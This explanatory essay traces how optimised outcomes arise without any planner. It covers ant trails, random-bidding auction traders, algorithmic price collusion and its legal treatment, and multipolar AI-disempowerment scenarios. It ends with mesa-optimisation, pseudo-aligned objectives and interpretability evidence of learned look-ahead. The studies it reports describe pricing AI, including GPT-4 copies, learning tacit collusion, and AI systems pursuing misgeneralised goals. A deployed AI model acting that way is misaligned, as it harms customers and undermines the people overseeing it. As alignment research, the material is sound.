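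In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) made one branch longer than the other, and the colony usually settled on the shorter one. To see why, suppose the short branch takes one minute to cross and the long branch takes two, and 50 ants set out on each. After a minute, the ants on the short branch reach the food. When they turn back, the trail at the food end is stronger on the short branch, so most of them return that way and mark it again. They get home after about two minutes, just as the other 50 are reaching the food. Ants then leaving the nest find more pheromone on the short branch and reinforce it further.

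Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, call this "implicit" evaluation. Ants on the shorter branch finish sooner and so reinforce it sooner, without any ant measuring or comparing the branches. They add that they know of no proof that trail-following finds the shortest path in general, since these experiments tested it under very restricted conditions.

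The mechanism fails if researchers add the short branch after an Argentine ant colony has formed a trail on the long one. The colony stays on the long branch. By the formula, after 500 ants have used the long branch, the chance that the next one tries the new branch is 20² / (520² + 20²), or about 1 in 680. A planner who wanted the shortest path would switch, but the ants follow the trail left by earlier ants, which is stronger on the long branch.

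Some other ants, including the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, can find a short branch even when it is added late. In a 1997 review of self-organisation in insect colonies, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues explain that a *Lasius niger* ant often turns round in the middle of a long branch when it is walking almost at right angles to the direction it needs. This, together with trail-following, lets the colony find the short branch. It depends on individual ants remembering the direction of the nest or the food, so each ant carries information about the goal, though not about the length of the path.

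Argentine ants can sometimes abandon their first path. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes an experiment in which they found the shortest route through a complex maze and then, when the researchers blocked it, found the new shortest route. This is compatible with the bridge result, because the blocked trail no longer led to food, while the long branch still did when the short one appeared.

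A colony may also minimise something other than distance. Turtle ants build trails along branches and vines, and *Distributed algorithms from arboreal ants for the shortest path problem* models how they can find the path with the fewest junctions.

### The rule that no ant follows

The choice formula suggests that an ant reacts disproportionately to a stronger trail, but the researchers fitted it to the behaviour of whole colonies, as Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) point out in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants*. Perna's team filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had already passed. They then compared the trail in front of an ant with its next turn, using about 600,000 observations.

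The ants turned towards the stronger side by an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides divided by their total, so 30 units against 10 had the same effect as 300 against 100. This proportional response, as if h were 1, would not seem to make a whole colony converge on one branch on its own. But real ants also wander at random around their preferred direction, and Perna and colleagues showed mathematically that proportional turning with this randomness can produce the disproportionate choices in the bridge formula. Simulated ants that followed the individual rule also formed trails. The formula with h equal to 2 therefore describes the colony's choice well, but not how an individual ant steers.

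An ant may not even need to detect that it has reached a fork. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* tested robots that were programmed only to wander and avoid obstacles. The robots could not recognise a fork or measure its angles, but they behaved much like Argentine ants when they reached one.

This makes the bridge a good example of an outcome that nothing represents. The pheromone represents only where ants have walked, so it steers them equally well to whichever branch has had more traffic, whether that is the short one or the long one.

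Not all insect construction is self-organised. Termites of the genus *Macrotermes* do build pillars that way, dropping soil pellets where there are already pellets, because the pellets give off a pheromone. If there are too few termites, the pheromone fades between visits and no pillar forms. But the chamber they build around their queen follows the outline of her body. She gives off a pheromone that weakens with distance, and workers build where its concentration is within a certain range. They will build new walls around a freshly killed queen put in a new place, but not around a wax dummy. Bonabeau and colleagues call the queen's pheromone a *template*, and they distinguish it from self-organisation because it supplies the pattern in advance. The difference is easy to miss if you only watch the walls and pillars go up.

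### Traders who bid at random

In a *double auction*, buyers and sellers both call out prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Economists measure its *allocative efficiency* by adding up everyone's gains from trade and dividing by the largest total possible. Suppose two buyers value an item at $100 and $60, and two sellers can supply one each at costs of $20 and $90. The largest possible gain is $80, when the $100 buyer buys from the $20 seller and the others don't trade. If the $60 buyer buys from the $20 seller and the $100 buyer buys from the $90 seller, the gains are $40 and $10, so efficiency is $50 out of $80, or 62.5%.

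Laboratory auctions with human traders come very close to the maximum possible gains from trade. Economists had usually credited this to people trying to maximise their profits. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested that explanation in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* by replacing the people with programs that bid at random.

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) describes teaching a course on program trading in which students traded in an auction with six buyers and six sellers. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties, although none of them knew the prediction. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one too. He and Gode wrote one that was a single line of code. As a seller, it offered a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer,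 it bid a random price between zero and the item's value to it. It had no memory and didn't learn, and its only constraint was that it couldn't propose a trade at a loss.

Prices varied more than they had with people, but they still converged to near the predicted range. Efficiency was about 99%, almost the same as with human traders. Gode and Sunder thought a bug must have caused this and spent months looking for it. They found and fixed many bugs, but the result didn't change.

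They also ran unconstrained traders, which could pay more for an item than it was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost. Prices then showed no sign of settling. Across the five markets in the 1993 paper, these traders achieved between about 49% and 90% efficiency, compared with at least 97% for the constrained traders and between 90% and 100% for people.

The four traders above show why the constraint matters. If the $100 buyer bids at random up to $100 and the $60 buyer bids at random up to $60, the first will bid higher 70% of the time. The auction gives priority to higher bids, so the item tends to go to the buyer who values it more, although neither is trying to outbid the other. If both could bid anything up to $200, each would win half the time, and their values would make no difference. Unconstrained traders also keep going until everyone has traded, which here gives a total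 gain of $50, whoever trades with whom.

Sunder describes another effect, which works against large mistakes. Suppose one buyer values an item at $1 and many others value it at less. Each bids a random amount up to what the item is worth to them, and the highest bid wins.

| Value to each person in the crowd | Chance that someone in the crowd wins | Value lost if so | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
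| $0.20 | 20% | $0.80 | $0.16 |
| $0.50 | 50% | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $0.80 | 80% | $0.20 | $0.16 |

With so many people in the crowd, its highest bid is almost exactly what the item is worth to them, so the crowd wins whenever the first buyer bids less than that. The larger a mistake would be, the less likely it is, and average efficiency is at least 75%. None of the bidders weighs the chance of winning against what is at stake, but the rules of the auction produce that balance. Letting sellers also make random offers raises the minimum to 81%, because more things then have to go wrong before the wrong person gets the item.

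Critics reply that the traders aren't as unintelligent as the name suggests. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* argues that Gode and Sunder's constraints are conditions of individual rationality, and *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* notes that the traders improve their position with every trade, though they don't maximise it. The critics are right, because a program that never accepts a loss is responding to its own costs and values, and the results without the constraint show how much this contributes. Sunder accepts that the constraint is a weak form of self-interest, but says that it is almost indistinguishable from a rule that traders must be able to pay for what they buy. The experiment therefore shows that a market can get within a few per cent of the best allocation even when its traders are very far from optimising and know nothing about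 the market as a whole, but not that it can do so without any purposeful behaviour.

### Consumers and firms that only look rational

Gode and Sunder's traders had a precedent in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) by the economist Gary Becker. Economists normally assume that people choose what suits them best, and derive from this the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises. Becker showed that the rule also holds on average for people who choose at random among the things they can afford.

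Suppose each shopper has $60 to divide between bread and other goods, and picks a division at random. On average they spend $30 on bread, which buys 15 loaves at $2 each or 10 at $3. They buy less at the higher price only because their money doesn't go as far, though someone who saw only the sales figures might conclude that they had thought carefully about the price.

The economist Armen Alchian had made a related argument about firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. After a while, the only people still driving would be on that road. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict this without knowing the travellers' reasons. Similarly, firms that make losses eventually close, so the surviving firms tend to be those whose practices happen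 to suit the market, whether or not their managers understand why.

Becker's result depends on a constraint that applies to everyone from the start, so it holds even when nobody fails. Alchian's relies on a filter in Nozick's sense, so it needs firms that differ and enough time for the bad ones to fail. The filter can also select only among practices that somebody has tried. If every road out of Chicago had too little petrol, the surviving drivers would be those whose cars used the least, but they might still be on a poor route.

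Both arguments weaken the common inference that if a firm's prices respond to costs as a profit-maximiser's would, its managers are calculating profits. Such a response is some evidence of calculation, but competition and limited budgets could produce much the same response without it. How firms respond to changed conditions is better evidence. A manager who understands her costs can adjust to a new tax before it takes effect, whereas competition can remove firms only after they have started to lose money.

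### Has the optimiser only moved?

Natural selection shaped the ants' responses, and people wrote the rules of the auction, so one could argue that the optimising happened earlier and that the ants and traders are only carrying out its results.

For the ants, this is true of the mechanism but not of the path. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that selection can act on traits such as how sensitive ants are to pheromone and how quickly the pheromone evaporates. A trail that evaporates quickly, for example, needs more ants to maintain it, so it may suit only large colonies. But no ancestor of these ants ever crossed that bridge, so selection explains only why ants respond to pheromone as they do. The bridge's layout and the ants' movements explain why this colony ended up on this branch. Natural selection also has no aims, so explaining the ants' behaviour by selection doesn't identify anyone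 who intended the short path.

In software based on ants, the optimiser has moved to the programmer, who chose the target, and to the part of the system that measures progress towards it. In *ant colony optimisation*, a program sends simulated ants through a network, for instance to find a short tour of many cities. In an early version, each ant completes its tour, and the program then adds artificial pheromone in inverse proportion to the tour's length, so each stretch of a 100 km tour gets twice as much as each stretch of a 200 km tour. Length affects real ants on a bridge through the time a crossing takes, but here the program calculates the length and rewards the tour accordingly. Dorigo and colleagues list this among the differences from real ants, along with the simulated ants' memory of past moves.

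An auction is a harder case because somebody may have set it up to achieve its results. Nozick asks whether such a market's achievements still have an invisible-hand explanation, and says the pattern is "invisible to those within the institution but not to its designers". He points out that markets in the West mostly developed bit by bit, as people extended particular markets without anyone planning the whole. Sunder likewise suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they helped the people who used them.

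Even in a deliberately designed auction, the invisible hand explains part of the outcome. The designer may know that high bids should have priority, but she doesn't know that one buyer values the item at $100 and another at $60. If she did, she could give it to the first buyer without an auction. Instead, she chooses rules that will work for many different sets of buyers, and the bids determine who gets what. She deserves credit for the market's tendency to be efficient, but she didn't choose the particular allocation and couldn't have specified it beforehand.

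### Prices that nobody agreed

The same reasoning applies to outcomes that are bad for most of the people involved. Many firms now let software set their prices. If two competitors' programs both learn to charge high prices because these are more profitable, customers may pay as much as they would if the firms had formed a cartel.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this with simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two programs repeatedly sold competing products, each choosing from 15 prices. They used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an entry for every combination of both programs' latest prices and the price it might set next, or 3,375 entries (15 × 15 × 15). Each entry was an estimate of the profit from setting that price, including profit in later rounds. After each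 round, the program adjusted the entry it had just used based on the profit it had made. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on.

In the main version, each item cost 1 to make. If each firm had set its most profitable price for a single round, given the other's price, both would have charged about 1.47 and made a profit of 0.223 per round. Acting together as a monopoly, they would have charged about 1.93 and made 0.337 each. The programs couldn't communicate, weren't programmed to cooperate and had no description of the market. They still learned to charge more than the competitive price, and typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit available to a monopoly.

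High prices like these are normally hard to sustain. If both firms are charging 1.93, either could cut its price to about 1.65 and raise its profit to 0.41 for one round. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and then both raised their prices again over several rounds. This retaliation made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had learned responses that looked much like those of a cartel.

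Each program optimised for its own profit, so this market did contain optimisers, but neither program's objective included the other's profit or a joint price. Firms in such a market may well welcome the high prices, but they needn't have planned them, and a manager who buys the software might not find out how the prices came about.

Several features of these simulations make them unlike real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, which would take centuries for a firm that changed its prices once a day. A firm could save time by training its software in simulation first, but the results would then depend on how well the simulation predicted its competitors' software. The programs could also experiment without losing real money, in a market where demand and the number of competitors stayed the same. With three or four firms instead of two, the extra profit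 was smaller. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined in detail how the algorithm works in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and concluded that it gave no immediate reason for alarm.

Large language models avoid the slow start because they begin with a lot of general knowledge about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. They told the models to pursue long-run profit and said nothing about colluding. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and the models' written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. When the prompt added that lower prices usually sell more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. So instructions that seem harmless can affect what customers pay. However, two copies of the same model are more likely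 to behave alike than the software of two real competitors, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Some evidence also comes from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which ones did from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs were learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers couldn't observe the programs themselves, so the study doesn't show whether the programs learned this, as Calvano's did, or somebody designed them to do it.

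### What competition law looks for

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, but not high prices themselves. As of late 2026, this is still the main obstacle to acting against software that has learned to keep prices high on its own.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, requires a "contract, combination … or conspiracy". EU law also covers *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Both systems allow a firm to watch its competitors' prices and adjust its own. Prohibiting this would be hard, because a ban would also cover a shop that lowers its prices to match the one next door.

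Competition law clearly applies when people agree on prices and software only carries out their agreement. In 2015, an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors, using pricing software to carry out the agreement. In the EU, the *Eturas* case (2016) concerned a booking system that limited the discounts travel agencies could offer. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew about the message announcing the limit could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion, unless they distanced themselves from it.

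Competitors that get their prices from the same supplier are harder to classify. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and accused it of using private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, also in 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Each hotel had chosen the software independently, and the claim didn't allege that the software pooled their confidential data.

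Some states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 makes it easier to bring a case about shared pricing algorithms and prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices these algorithms recommend. New York has passed a law barring landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates several landlords' data.

These rules all depend on an agreement, coercion or a shared service. Calvano's two programs involve none of these, because each learns separately from public prices. The legal test is therefore something like intention, which the programs don't need to produce the same outcome. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed instead prohibiting certain kinds of pricing algorithm, such as those that punish a competitor for cutting its price. Regulators could test for this by giving a program a series of competitors' prices and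 observing its responses, much as the researchers did when they forced a price cut. Punishment might still be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition, since both involve answering a low price with another low price.

### When replacing a participant changes nothing

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls some processes of this general kind *robust agent-agnostic processes*. Such a process leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. If one refuses or disappears, another takes over its role.

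His main example is a hypothetical economy in which companies use AI to automate their management. Automated companies work faster and trade more and more with one another, so any company that holds back loses business to those that don't. People find it harder and harder to follow what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, although nobody decided that they should. Replacing one reckless company with a careful one would not help, because competitors would soon displace the careful one.

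Only some of the earlier examples pass this test. A colony that loses one ant still settles on a path, and an auction with hundreds of traders can lose one without much effect. But the high prices in Calvano's market depend on both programs. If we replace one of them with a program that always charges the competitive price, the other does best by charging it too. The German petrol stations showed a similar pattern. An unplanned outcome can therefore still depend on every participant.

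The random traders kept the auction efficient only while they were barred from trading at a loss, and efficiency fell when all of them lost that constraint. So Critch's claim that an outcome doesn't depend on who the agents are is plausible if we replace them one at a time, but it would be false if we could change all of them at once.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually took over these roles, people would lose influence, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Each replacement could make sense to the person who chose it, because the AI was cheaper or better at the job. Losing influence in one area might also make it harder to resist losing it in another.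 For example, companies that no longer relied on workers might use their money to influence the government.

One reply is that individual choices explain all of this. Every company in Critch's story automates because its managers decide to, and they could decide otherwise. If AI systems served the people they worked for, those people could use them to foresee the danger and coordinate against it. On this view, talking about a process explains nothing beyond what the choices already explain, and it may excuse the people who made them.

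The list of choices explains how the outcome came about, but to prevent the outcome we also need to know what would have happened if one manager had refused. If a competitor would have taken her customers and done the same thing, her choice explains why her company did it but not why it happened at all. Nozick gives an example in which individual choices explain even less. A pattern arises at random in some societies, and something eliminates every society without it. The elimination explains why all surviving societies have the pattern, whatever anyone in them chose.

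The reply is stronger as an objection to the word "robust". Critch and Kulveit describe what might happen and why, but they haven't shown that real institutions would keep going in the same direction if people objected. Governments sometimes change the conditions for every company at once. In the 1980s, a manufacturer that stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer could expect to lose sales to those that continued. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then limited production in all the countries that joined, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Kulveit and his colleagues would answer that a treaty like this needs governments that still depend on their citizens, and that they expect this dependence to weaken.

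## When selection produces an optimiser: mesa-optimisation

Natural selection can't plan ahead, but it has produced people, who can. So a process that contains no optimiser can still create one. This matters to people who train AI systems, because training is also a kind of selection, and it doesn't reveal how the resulting system works.

### How training selects a network

A *neural network* is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Its programmers choose the form of the calculation but not the parameters. These usually start out random, and the training program adjusts them by gradient descent, the method used earlier to find the square root of 2.

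Suppose a tiny network multiplies one input by a parameter a, multiplies another by a parameter b, and adds the results. With a = 3 and b = 1, inputs of 2 and 1 give an output of 7. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 9. The training program calculates how steeply this error changes with each parameter, which gives slopes of −12 for a and −6 for b, and then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 3.12 and b becomes 1.06. The output rises to 7.3 and the squared error falls to 7.29. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, and the program repeats the adjustment for a huge number of examples.

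Gradient descent keeps a single set of parameters and calculates which small change would help, whereas evolution produces a population of variants and discards the worse ones. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) points out that gradient descent converges to one local minimum and can't explore solutions elsewhere.

But both processes can retain any internal method that produces good results, and this similarity matters more here than their differences. In training, the error depends only on the network's outputs, so the method might be a store of memorised answers, a rule of thumb or a search through possible answers.

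### Base and mesa-optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for networks that search. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. This definition is stricter than the one used so far, and it excludes the bottle cap.

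- The *base optimiser* is the process that selects the system, such as gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses.
- A *mesa-optimiser* is a selected system that is itself an optimiser in the strict sense, and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to choose among its options.
- The *behavioural objective* is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

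Everything has a behavioural objective if trivial ones count. A brick achieves the goal of behaving like a brick, but saying so is as uninformative as saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is. A claim that something has a mesa-objective, however, is about its mechanism and can be false. For example, training optimises an image classifier to label pictures accurately, but the classifier doesn't generally search through labels for the most accurate one.

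If the calculation a network carries out is a search, the network itself is the mesa-optimiser, not a small agent hidden somewhere inside it.

Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. A system that searches for routes to doors would get the same score as one that searches for routes to red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first would go to the door and the second to the chair. The second system is *pseudo-aligned* because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training examples but not everywhere. The *inner alignment problem* is making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The *outer alignment problem* is making sure that the base objective is what the programmers wanted.

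### People and fitness

The standard example of a mesa-optimiser is a human being. To a first approximation, evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive fitness. Plants respond to their surroundings in ways that evolution has already fixed, but people can also work out what to do in situations that none of their ancestors met. They use this ability for their own ends, and hardly anyone's main aim is to make their genes more common. Someone who decides not to have children, for example, may achieve her own aims very well even though her inclusive fitness is very low.

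Hubinger and colleagues say they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and it does have problems. Unlike training, evolution has no written objective. People also keep acquiring goals throughout their lives, whereas a network's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends.

It isn't clear that even people, the standard example of a mesa-optimiser, meet the strict definition, which requires a search guided by a represented objective. Someone choosing lunch may compare two or three options and never think of most of the others, and nobody has found a single explicit objective in the brain that ranks them.

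The more important part of the analogy still holds, which is that the criterion that selects a system can differ from the goal the system pursues. Someone who uses contraception is pursuing a goal other than having as many children as possible, however her brain makes the decision.

### When would training favour search?

A network can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following a few simple rules, without searching. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a move for each. Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce a network that searches in cases like chess.

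The first reason is variety. They assume that good performance needs a certain amount of optimisation, measured in bits, as Yudkowsky does. The base optimiser can supply it beforehand by tuning the network's responses, or the network can supply it on the spot by searching. Suppose there are N situations, each needing a completely different response, and training supplies P bits altogether. Producing a network that can do x bits of search takes f(x) of those bits, and the training program divides the rest equally among the situations. Each situation then gets

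(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The first term shrinks as N grows, but x doesn't, because the network can use its whole search on whichever situation it is in. Here are some results if P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x²:

| Number of situations | Best amount of search, in bits | Total per situation with that search | Total per situation with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
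| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

So search makes little difference with 20 situations but a tenfold difference with 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and two of them matter a lot.

One assumption is that every situation needs a completely different response. Variety favours search only when rules stored for some situations don't work in others. In chess, attacking two pieces at once with a knight is a good idea in many positions, so tuning for one position also helps in others. If 1,000 situations fall into 20 groups and the same response works throughout each group, N is effectively 20, and search has little advantage.

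The table also assumes that a little search takes very few bits. But a search may be useless without parts that generate options, predict their results and score them. Suppose these parts take 300 bits. With 200 situations, the best network still searches and gets about 8.4 bits per situation, compared with 5 for a network that doesn't search. But a network that has used 300 bits on the parts and can't yet search gets only 3.5. This is a fitness valley, and gradient descent may fail to cross it for the same reason that a population may. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. The valley may be shallower if the parts are useful separately. For instance, predicting an opponent's reply helps a chess player avoid blunders even if she considers only one move.

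Their second reason is compression. Writing down the route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits, and a longer maze needs more. A program that can search any maze stays the same length. If training favours simple networks, it may therefore favour search, perhaps even when there is only one maze to learn.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a short program can still take a lot of calculation to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles it until it happens to be in order. With ten cards this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, and with 20 it takes more than two billion billion. Human programmers often prefer short programs because they save the programmers time. But a typical network does a fixed amount of calculation whatever method it uses, so a shorter description saves no calculation, and a search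 uses calculation that could have gone into better stored responses.

This seems to me the strongest objection to the compression argument, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimisers. The post allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for a stored rule to exploit. It also suggests that evolution was under more pressure to compress than gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connections directly. Evolution selects DNA, and the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections.

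A small network can't store many responses, which could favour search, but it may also be too small to run a search.

Some replies to the post are about what "search" means. One commenter uses it for any general method that takes an objective and returns a plan. By this definition, people search even though they spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. The post's author uses it to mean evaluating many candidates, and so calls human reasoning "not very search-like". Another commenter expects networks to learn a mixture, in which rules of thumb narrow the options and a small search chooses among them. That seems more likely than networks learning only rules of thumb or only search.

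The objection from fixed calculation has also weakened since the 2022 post. Developers now train many language models to write out long reasoning before answering, so a model can do more calculation on a hard problem, and can try an approach and abandon it. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that storing intermediate results would make it easier for a system to learn to search.

### Selection and control

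The strict definition leaves out many things that are good at reaching goals. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 definition, Abram Demski divides optimisation into two types. In *selection*, a process can try an option, find out how good it is and discard it, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, every action counts and affects which options are available later. A heat-seeking missile is a controller, because it gets only one flight. Selection includes both natural selection and someone comparing flats online before renting one.

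The two types need different measurements. We can measure how well a selection process has done by comparing its choice with an option picked at random from the same list. The missile has no such list, so we have to imagine where it would have gone otherwise, and there's no obvious baseline for that.

A chess program both searches and controls. Each move it plays counts, but it chooses that move by trying out many others that it never plays. Demski says that the best way we know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. But the search can only be as good as the model of the world it uses. A driver with an old map may find the shortest route on it, only to discover that the route crosses a bridge that no longer exists. For this reason, one commenter rejects the suggestion that everything with an internal search is an optimising system in Flint's sense.

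The boundary between selection and control is hard to define. Someone choosing among slot machines can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but each attempt costs money, so Demski counts this as control. Evolution is obviously selection, even though its earlier attempts are not just practice for a final output. After trying several definitions, Demski remains unsure and considers whether the distinction is partly between two ways of analysing the same system.

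He thinks things become "agent-like" before they contain a search, though he doesn't claim the strict definition is wrong. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model and steer by a formula. It represents both the target and the world, but by the strict definition it has no goal. Hubinger and colleagues also concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

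The better definition depends on what we are worried about. It makes sense to look for a search if the worry is that a system will compare plans and choose a deceptive one. But controllers can also steer towards the wrong outcome, so excluding them is a mistake if that is the worry.

### The lander that goes to the wrong place

*Malign generalization without internal search* gives an example of steering towards the wrong outcome. A program learns to land a spacecraft on a pad between two flags. During training the pad is always red, and the program ends up with rules like these:

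- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If it is to the right, swap the two settings.
- If it is directly below, run both at 35%.

If the real pad is blue and there is a red crater nearby, the program will skilfully guide the craft into the crater. It doesn't compare plans or contain a score for being on red ground.

In the terminology used here, the program is an optimiser, because it is a distinguishable part of the system and steers the craft to a small target from many starting points. It isn't a mesa-optimiser, because it doesn't search. People disagree about whether it "really" optimises partly because some mean the first term and others mean the second.

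A more substantial disagreement appears in the discussion below the post, where Evan Hubinger replies that such a system just has an objective made up of several cases, and that it would still need optimisation to become capable enough to be a serious risk. The post's author answers that we could invent an objective like this for anything, including a calculator. He is right about the simple lander, since restating its rules as an objective doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from the rules. Hubinger's reply is stronger for a more advanced version, in which the rules call on subroutines that can prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. The outer rules still determine where such a system goes, but much of its ability to get there comes from the searches.

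*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) avoids the dispute by defining this sort of failure without assuming anything about internal structure. That is sensible for anyone who wants to know what a system will do wrong. But someone who wants to correct the system by finding and editing its objective needs to know whether it has one. The simple lander, for example, has only rules to edit.

### Solving a problem inside the prompt

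Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks for features that the Hubinger definition involves or suggests, such as representing a future event, comparing alternatives, or using the same objective in many situations. These are separate findings, and a network could represent a future event without doing the other two.

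One early line of work found a different case, a network that improves an answer step by step. *Transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without changing their parameters. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues studied how simple transformers do this with regression problems, in which the network must infer a numerical rule from examples.

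Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and asks what goes with 4. We could guess that the answer is w times the input, start with w = 0 and improve w by gradient descent. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1.4, then 1.82, then about 1.95. The predictions for 4 are 5.6, 7.28 and 7.78, which approach the right answer, 8.

We can also get the first prediction without calculating w. For each pair, multiply its two numbers together and then by 4, add up the results, and multiply the total by 0.05:

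0.05 × (1 × 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 × 4 + 3 × 6 × 4) = 5.6.

A simplified form of *attention*, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, can compute this kind of sum. Each layer of the network can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out parameters that do this, and reported strong evidence that training produced the same solution. Deeper networks learned a faster variant, which the researchers called GD++.

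Later papers disagreed about the method. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a version of gradient descent that adapts its steps to the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the networks use a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Such a method takes into account how the slope changes, so in our example it could get from 0 to the right value of w in a single step.

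Whichever method they use, these networks solve a problem that first appears in the prompt. But this is a weak example of mesa-optimisation. Nothing in it represents a future event, and the network doesn't need to compare candidates or calculate the total error, just as the square-root program never used the quantity it was minimising. The evidence comes from networks trained on random linear problems, so it doesn't show that large language models learn from their prompts in the same way.

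### A future move on the chessboard

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network processes each position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Even so, it plays very strongly, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

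The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network stores separate numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could test, in three ways, whether its numbers for h4 affect the choice of the knight move.

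1. They replaced the numbers for one square, partway through the calculation, with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the third move would land, such as h4, the log-odds of the right first move fell by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also tested 61 other squares, and even the most influential of these in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.
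2. They found a component that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. They blocked just this link, which is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log-odds by over 1.5, enough to take 50% to 18%. Blocking the component's other 4,095 links had a much smaller effect.
3. They trained a *probe*, a simple model that takes the network's internal numbers as its input, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time. With a version of Leela whose parameters were random, it was right only 15% of the time.

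The probe shows that the information is in the network, and the first two experiments show that it affects the choice of move. Together they are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues deliberately picked puzzles where looking ahead was likely to help, and they say they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

Leela may also be an unusually favourable case for finding learned look-ahead, because training taught the network to imitate the results of a search by an earlier version of the engine. Look-ahead would be more surprising in a network trained only to win.

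### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

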